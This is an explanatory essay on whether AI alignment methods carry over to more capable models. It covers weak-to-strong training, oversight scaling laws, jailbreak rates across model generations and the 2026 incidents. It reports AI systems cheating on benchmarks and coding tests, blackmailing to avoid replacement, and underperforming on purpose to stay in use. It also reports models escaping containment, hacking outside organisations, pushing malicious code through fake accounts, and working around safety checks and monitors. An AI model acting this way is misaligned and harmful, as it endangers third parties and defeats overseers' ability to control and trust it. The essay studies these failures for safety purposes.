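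A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about the task from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher's.

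Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 percent from teachers closer to their own level. In reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent. This is the most worrying of the three results because developers use reward models to align chatbots.

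Burns and colleagues also used a small model to train a somewhat larger one, which then trained a still larger one, for three rounds. This helped on chess, where students had recovered less performance as the gap between them and their teachers widened. In early trials, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling, where a narrower gap had made little difference.

The results may be too optimistic about future systems. A very capable model will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4 had also seen many human-level answers during its earlier training, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. The measure also can't be used on tasks too hard for people to grade, because researchers won't have the correct answers they need to find the ceiling.

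Weak supervisors may be more useful as critics than as teachers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On a set of hard science questions, the share for which at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 84 to 90 percent with ordinary critiques, but was 83 percent with the most misleading ones. On a test of following instructions, the same measure rose from 78 to 91 percent with ordinary critiques and to 88 percent with the worst ones, so much of that gain probably came from having a second try. When they later trained the larger model on critiques, they kept only those that had led to a correct answer, which again requires knowing the answer.

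### Methods discovered by AI agents

Having AI systems improve weak-to-strong generalization would be an early step in Leike's plan to have models align their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the student had four billion, and the task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap.

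Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over for five days. Each could run experiments, exchange findings and code with the others, and send its predictions to a server that returned a score. Together they recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

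*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains some of the methods. One, which recovered 93 percent, searched the student's internal signals for a pattern that seemed to track the right answer, and gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with that pattern. It then adjusted the student to prefer the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appeared.

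The comparison with people is uneven. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to find a method that happened to suit that test. How well their methods worked elsewhere is therefore more informative than the 97 percent.

The researchers tested the two best methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. One recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

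Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent on the original task. The method needs the student to have clear preferences between replies before training, and the preferences they measured on Anthropic's own data were too weak. They suspect a better way of asking would have brought out stronger ones. This failure is limited evidence because it comes from one trial of one method, but that trial is the part of the study closest to what a developer would need.

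Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them to find out. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

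A follow-up had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents trained small models and received scores on three to five tests per problem. Methods that damaged a model's general abilities didn't count. The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest result for sycophancy and the highest for exploiting flawed measures of success.

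Results on all ten problems also improved on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, some from a different developer. This is good evidence that the methods carry over to larger models for failures that people can already measure, but only over a small increase in size, since the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters. In the project's trial on Claude Opus 4.8, the agents worked directly on that model, so the result doesn't show whether methods carry over from small models.

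The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could keep improving theirs for up to two days. Monitors found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

### Overseers and the systems they check

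Training is only part of the staircase. At each step, a trusted model or person must also notice if the next system misbehaves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, and rated each side with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the other side's is H, the overseer wins with probability

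p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent. An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The researchers measured models' general ability separately from their ratings in each game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They fitted lines showing how much each side's play improved with general ability, then estimated the overseer's chances against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

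| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | System overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role play | Overseer | 9.4% |

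Debate's success rate looks much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow the overseer to take several smaller steps if that helps. In the calculation, an overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every check has to succeed, so the total chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether smaller steps help depends on whether the overseer or the system being checked has the advantage when both are equally capable.

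Suppose, for illustration, that both sides improve at the same rate and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability. If the system is 400 points more capable than the overseer, that advantage is canceled, and a single check succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all the checks succeed falls to 52 percent because there are more checks to fail. If the overseer instead has no advantage at equal ability, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time, and two smaller checks both succeed 6 percent of the time.

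Making each new model only slightly stronger than the last therefore doesn't help if the task of catching misbehavior doesn't favor the overseer. Developers would first have to find forms of oversight that do favor the overseer, for example by giving it information that the system being overseen can't control.

The percentages are poor predictions of how well real oversight would work. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, measured only single steps, and assumed that the steps were independent. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended, not because the flaws were harder to spot. In Wargames, another model judged whether the escape had succeeded, so a convincing story could count as a success without showing that the model could really escape.

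### Forecasting misalignment before training

A developer who could predict how a stronger model would respond to training could avoid creating a misaligned one. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such responses can be predicted. They further trained 17 models, using a total of 32 sets of examples, and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior before and after. Some sets were harmless, while others contained a narrow fault, such as business advice that flattered the user. Forecasters then had to predict which kinds of misbehavior would appear in the five strongest models after training on data that was also new to the forecasters.

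The main score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the fault appeared than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Three leading AI models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when given a sample of the training data and a description of the model trained on it. They scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when also given the results from weaker models trained on the same data. Results from a single weaker model provided most of the improvement, and adding more than about seven didn't help further.

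The best forecaster scored 0.80 without any results from training on the data in question. An AI agent read the data and rated how strongly it encouraged misbehavior, and a simple formula combined this rating with other information, including how often each fault had appeared in weaker models trained on other data. Leaving out these fault rates lowered the score to 0.66, while leaving out the agent's rating lowered it only to 0.74. So even the best forecaster depended heavily on predecessors, mainly to learn which faults are common.

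Predecessors are less useful for predicting how a particular model will react to particular data. Among the weaker models, up to 40 percent of the variation in whether a fault appeared came from the specific pairing of model and data, although this figure includes random noise. On a test set split evenly between cases with and without a new fault, the best forecaster was right about 70 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help screen data, but not to decide whether a powerful system is safe.

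The experiment covered only one kind of training, with about 1,000 examples at a time, and measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real set of conversations, the trained models usually gave better answers to such questions. Longer simulated conversations with one of the models showed no clear benefit.

### Results that depended on the model or the test

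Earlier researchers had found that models trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems behaved better themselves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests this on a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice, another trained on 230,000 in which it makes the misaligned choice, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

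On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier research. In more realistic conversations, the aligned documents were no better overall than the misaligned ones, and worse on one test. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three copies scored about the same. A team using only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the method worked.

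This negative result applies to one set of documents, not to early alignment training in general. OpenAI also left out its usual safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the test doesn't show how the documents would work in combination with that training.

The effect of a prompt can depend just as much on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with instructions to help users check the models' answers, for instance by pointing out assumptions and uncertainties. Raters who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored the results from 0 to 2. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot, without the instructions.

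With only 180 conversations across three models and four sets of instructions, the experiment could have missed small effects, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to dismiss. Since the models come from different companies, the contrast doesn't show what happens between one version of a model and the next. But a developer who had tried the prompt only on GPT-4o would have discarded something that worked perfectly on a newer model, so evidence from an old model can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

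### Small public copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose a law to help outside researchers study the most advanced systems. A company would have to publish a small version of each such model, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, within one to three months of releasing the original. The company would train the small version on the same data, then further train it to imitate the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost at about $93,000 for a version with eight billion parameters.

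The proposal depends on whether safety methods carry over from the small version to the large one. Much of the evidence concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal signals to change its behavior. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behavior in several models. They then took a vector found in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion.

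In these experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposed law it would be 20 to 200 times the size. The experiments also covered behavior that the smaller model already showed, whereas some of the most serious problems may appear only in the larger model.

Upadhyay and colleagues also say that Burns and colleagues recovered over 90 percent of GPT-4's performance with GPT-2 as the teacher. Burns and colleagues reported recovering nearly 80 percent of the gap, on language tasks only, with a small model from the GPT-4 family as the teacher. A share of performance also looks more impressive than a share of the gap because it includes what the teacher could already do. In the example where the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student reaches 90 percent of the ceiling's score but recovers only 60 percent of the gap,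 and the teacher had already reached 75 percent of the ceiling's score.

Small versions would still be useful because they would let many more people look for promising methods, which the company could then try on the large model. They couldn't replace that trial, and they would arrive too late to inform the large model's release, though perhaps in time for its successor's.

### Developing methods on an old model only

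In a more demanding experiment, researchers would spend a year or more developing alignment methods using only an old model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, then apply those methods unchanged to a far more capable model. The experiment would test whether the methods prevent failures that newer models have shown, such as the Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Success would show that the methods still worked after a very large increase in ability. If years of work on the old model produced nothing that helped, that would be a strong reason to doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence on the first try.

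Burns and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. While developing their methods, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, and the methods still worked on the held-out model and tasks. But GPT-4 belonged to the same family as the models used in development, and the tasks had known answers.

The larger experiment would be hard to run fairly. Researchers already know how newer models have failed, so they could aim their methods at those failures without meaning to. GPT-4o is also too weak to attempt most of what a newer model could do as an agent, so they would have few relevant failures to practice on. This shortage is part of what the experiment is meant to test, since developers preparing for a much stronger system will face it too.

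The main objection is that such an experiment could not show that the methods will work on future systems, although one clear failure would show that they don't work across the gap between the two models tested. A success would show only that they worked on one existing model, and people need to know whether they will work on later ones, including the first whose failure nobody could correct. Repeating the experiment with other pairs of models would help only slowly, since by Littlewood and Strigini's rule even ten successes in a row would leave real doubt about the next.

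A failure would also be limited evidence, because developers don't normally go straight from a model like GPT-4o to one several generations later. Methods that failed across that distance might still work from each model to the next. Researchers could check by developing separate sets of methods on models one, two and three generations older than a new model, then applying them all to the new one. If the methods from older models did steadily worse, developers would have some idea of how large a step they could risk. If every set failed at the same point, for instance once the new model could recognize a test, smaller steps would not have helped.

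## What successive released models have shown

AI companies have been running an uncontrolled version of this experiment for years. They release a model, learn how it misbehaves, change their training methods and release another. If what they learn carries over, each generation should be better aligned than the last. The comparison is rough, because a new model usually differs from the old one in size, data and training at once.

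Some researchers find the record reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures. In his view, models cost so much to build, and progress has been so smooth, that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the same article, Leike agrees with Hubinger that the hardest part is still to come.

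### Automated audits of Claude

Much of the evidence for improvement comes from automated audits, which Leike described in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario involving, for example, a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless people come to harm. The agent plays out the scenario with the model under test and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model reads and scores the record. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

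Early in 2025, Leike was getting nervous because companies had begun to use far more reinforcement learning and the resulting models had faults. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

Audit results then improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly matched it. Anthropic had also written training data to discourage blackmail and similar behavior, and its tests found almost none from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

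Some of this improvement might have come from models recognizing the audits and behaving better during them. Leike's team estimated this effect with tools that examine a model's internal signals. While developing Opus 4.5, they found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more likely to recognize tests. The finished model recognized tests less often and misbehaved less. If test recognition had been hiding a lot of misbehavior, reducing recognition should have exposed more of it. Leike concluded that the effect was minor compared with the overall progress, but said he couldn't speak for other companies' models. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one model whose training may have changed in other ways too.

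Later generations have improved less steadily. By September 2026 Anthropic was releasing its most capable model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, with fewer safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly behind the earlier Opus 5 in the automated audit but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more likely than Opus 5 to go along with misuse, and less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Whether it is better aligned than Opus 5 depends on how much weight one gives each fault.

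Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, a less artificial setting than an audit. The model sometimes worked around safety checks or started other agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million, and in each case the aim was to finish the user's task.

In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The audit had improved since Mythos 5, but the company had become less sure how much it could learn from its assessments.

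### Resistance to harmful requests

Outside researchers have compared generations on the narrower question of how often people can get a model to help with something harmful. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Professional testers had written the prompts to get around the models' safeguards, and half of the prompts included images. People rated how harmful each reply was. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

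| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

Claude remained the safest family even though its rate doubled. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on this test, so part of the increase may be a result of making the models more useful.

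Seventeen people rated the older models' replies and twelve rated the newer models' replies, so if the second group was stricter, it could have made the newer models look less safe. Strictness alone can't easily explain the results, though, because it should also have raised the attack success rates for Pixtral and Qwen, which fell. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the older GPT and Claude models. Both show that attacks became more successful overall, but in one set GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to prompts without images, and in the other it was less vulnerable.

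Sonnet 4.5 did badly in this comparison and well in Leike's, but the two results are compatible. Ford and colleagues compared it with Sonnet 3.5, not Sonnet 4, and looked only at single replies to harmful requests, while the audits also cover what a model does on its own initiative over a longer exchange. A developer can reduce one kind of fault while another gets worse.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. A program started with 400 harmful requests, varied the tactics over 200 rounds and kept the most successful attack of each kind. Another AI model judged the replies.

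| Model | Parameters | Success of attacks developed against it | Success of the original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. But Mitra ran the program only three times on each model, and the results for Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7 to 30.6 percent. All three results for Gemma 3 were higher than all three for Gemma 2, but chance alone would separate two groups of three this completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The first version of the study, from June 2026, claimed statistical significance, but Mitra withdrew the claim in November after finding an error in the code.

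Gemma 3 was the first of the four models that could handle images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disrupted its earlier safety training. Changes in the training data could also explain the result, or greater capability might have given an attacker more to exploit. Google's next model did better.

The study also shows how little an attack on one generation reveals about another. When Mitra tried the attacks developed against other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5 to 6.7 percent succeeded, compared with about a third of those developed against Gemma 3 itself. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the program selects whatever works on its target. Even so, a developer who checked Gemma 3 only with attacks saved from its predecessors would have missed most of its weaknesses. The type of weakness changed as well. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83 percent of the time on Gemma 3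 and 2 percent on Gemma 4, while those involving misinformation still succeeded about half the time on Gemma 4. (The exact rates depend on the judge. A larger model agreed with it on only 34 of 46 replies that it had labeled harmful.)

### The incidents of 2026

Two serious incidents in 2026 came from models acting on their own initiative, not from users trying to make them cause harm. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on a practice network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that some of the models had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

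In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

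Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in Anthropic's general releases. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, adds that a mistake in the instructions had made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to complete within the rules. These conditions do not excuse the result, which Anthropic called "a serious failure of alignment".

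AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In one set of replays they let the model continue, and in another they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

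With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm real people. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the other six models they compared also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. For some of these models, though, the mismatch between answers and actions was less clear when the researchers asked a simpler question.

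This matters for verification because asking a model questions is the easiest way to test it. A developer who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have concluded, correctly in a sense, that it understood the limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this.

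A history limited to released models would leave out the unreleased OpenAI model that broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It would also leave out early versions of Claude Opus 4, which Leike says had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic corrected before release. Released models can therefore become safer from one generation to the next while unreleased versions become more dangerous. On a first critical try, one of those unreleased versions could cause the harm.

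### Whether earlier models had given warning

AISI knew before its July test that models would break rules to complete a cyber task. On 22 July, three days before the incident began, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on such tasks. All five had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. More than a year earlier, Sonnet 3.7 had often cheated on coding tests, a milder sign of the same fault.

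These tests correctly indicated the kind of failure to expect, but not its severity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behavior was more severe than AISI had anticipated. Cheating on a practice problem harms nobody, and it was not obvious that a stronger model would deceive a stranger when it faced a similar obstacle.

A much closer precedent had gone unnoticed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August. By then it had searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three similar incidents, but that search had missed some records. It later searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. In all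 four cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

If someone had found the January incident immediately, AISI and Anthropic would have had six months to prepare. NASA's managers saw the damage to the Shuttle's O-rings and explained it away, but in this case the evidence went unread among millions of records. This problem will probably grow as models produce more records.

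The audits gave less warning than the cheating tests. In January, Leike reported that blackmail and similar behavior had almost disappeared. This was true in the scenarios Anthropic used, but they did not resemble a situation where a model is stuck on a hard task and has internet access. Developers had corrected a fault they knew how to measure, and the next serious failure was of a different kind.

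### Better behavior or better test recognition

Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI replayed the incident. The best of them, Opus 5.5, made no attacks. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues offer another partial explanation. Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that reasoned this way generally didn't attack.

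If training improved the model's behavior, the model should also behave well when nobody is testing it, but if it only recognized the replay, it might still attack a real person. More replays of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because the model can recognize those too. The researchers left out the replay results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the model recognized the simulation too often for them to trust any conclusion.

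Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During the original incident, Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned, often on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model knew it was in one.

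Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can increase covert misbehavior, and there is evidence that adding awareness reduces it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehavior decreased after researchers inserted passages in which a model recognized a test, taken from other records, into a model's written reasoning. Deleting such passages increased covert misbehavior but did not account for all of the model's behavior, perhaps because deletion does not remove whatever in the model produced them.

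Recognition of tests has also become more common, at least in Anthropic's models. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, gives the share of audit records in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, as judged from its internal signals. The figure was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card barely estimates how much the model's behavior changed as a result, or in which direction.

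For a rough estimate, suppose that recognizing a test prevents all misbehavior, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 are otherwise equally prone to it. An audit could then detect misbehavior only in records where the model doesn't recognize the test, which make up 68 percent for Opus 5 and 57 percent for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 would appear to misbehave about 16 percent less often (57 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.84) without being any better aligned. Test recognition alone would not explain a much larger improvement.

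This assumes that the records in which a model recognizes a test are otherwise typical, which is probably wrong. The scenarios most likely to elicit misbehavior, such as an imminent shutdown with a convenient way to prevent it, also look the most contrived. If nearly all the misbehavior would have occurred in those scenarios, the tests could miss nearly all of it because the model recognized them.

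Other companies' models pose the same problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found that Muse Spark, a model from Meta, openly stated that it recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and described scenarios as classic traps for testing alignment. It still acted covertly, and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep it in use. A model that recognizes a test may therefore still fail it, so test recognition doesn't make every good result worthless.

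Developers could learn more by repeating Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.5, which reduced the model's ability to recognize tests and checked whether it behaved worse. They could also compare audit results with monitoring of ordinary use, as long as the monitoring can detect the same faults.

### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by changing how it trains models as well as how it tests them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

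Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules that came with the two-week pause. Automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or test.

On 20 September, about a month later, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

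OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system that followed. The system divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

- During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. Staff can order a halt that stops a training job's model output within 35 seconds.
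- Before its own staff can use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment. It then monitors that use closely.
- When it releases the model to the public, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, not only before a model is released. Ideally, this would be a full safety case covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of past incidents. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", so it is still some way from meeting it.

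Moving the checks earlier makes sense, because both OpenAI models escaped before release. Most of the new measures are forms of control, not alignment, so they limit the damage even if alignment training fails to carry over to the next model. But an environment that holds one model may also fail to hold a more capable one, and the second escape came after OpenAI had tightened its rules in response to the first. Using OpenAI's strongest models to test the barriers should help the tests keep up with newer models, provided that the models doing the testing report everything they find.

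The monitors have a similar weakness because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which, Fortune notes, does not always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Mythos 5 poses a different problem, because the reasoning it wrote down may simply have been wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the company's own monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

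Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios reported in August that the company believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. By then, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the break-ins don't directly refute the claim, but testers will often have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do.

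OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. It says each new level of capability brings complexity that did not exist at the level below. If that is right, a safety case written for one model would need fresh evidence for the next, even if the first had turned out well.

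## Proof and inspection as substitutes for trial

A developer who could verify a model from its design would need neither predecessors nor risky trials. Physicists came close to this with the untested uranium bomb, because they had measured nearly all the quantities that determined its behavior. The nearest equivalent for software is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

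### What a proof covers and leaves out

A neural network consists of many small units that each do a simple calculation. Take a unit that receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

max(0, 2a − b).

The output is 2a − b, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output never exceeds 2. Interval reasoning finds the lowest and highest values of each part in turn.

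1. 2a is between 0 and 2.
2. −b is between −1 and 0.
3. Their sum is therefore between −1 and 2.
4. Replacing negative values with 0 leaves an output between 0 and 2.

This proves the limit for infinitely many inputs without running the unit, whereas 3,000 successful random tests would still not rule out failures on about 1 input in 1,000.

Interval reasoning gets less precise as calculations get longer. Suppose a second unit takes the first unit's output and subtracts 2a. The method treats the two quantities as if they varied independently, so it puts the result between −2 and 2. But both depend on a, and the true range is −1 to 0. In a large network this overestimate can grow from layer to layer until the proven range is too wide to be useful. Other methods track these dependencies, but they need far more computation.

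Even an exact proof covers only what is in its statement. If a faulty sensor sends 1.5 for a, the output can reach 3. The proof also doesn't show that 2 is a safe limit, or that the chip does the arithmetic correctly. An engineer could have validly proved that the critical number in Ariane's guidance software would always fit its format at Ariane 4's speeds, and Ariane 5 would still have broken up.

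### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of assurance to whole AI systems and their effects on the world. They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems, partly because a deceptive model might recognize that it is being tested. Their alternative has three components, each of which can be weak or strong.

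| Component | What it provides | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A description of how the system's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
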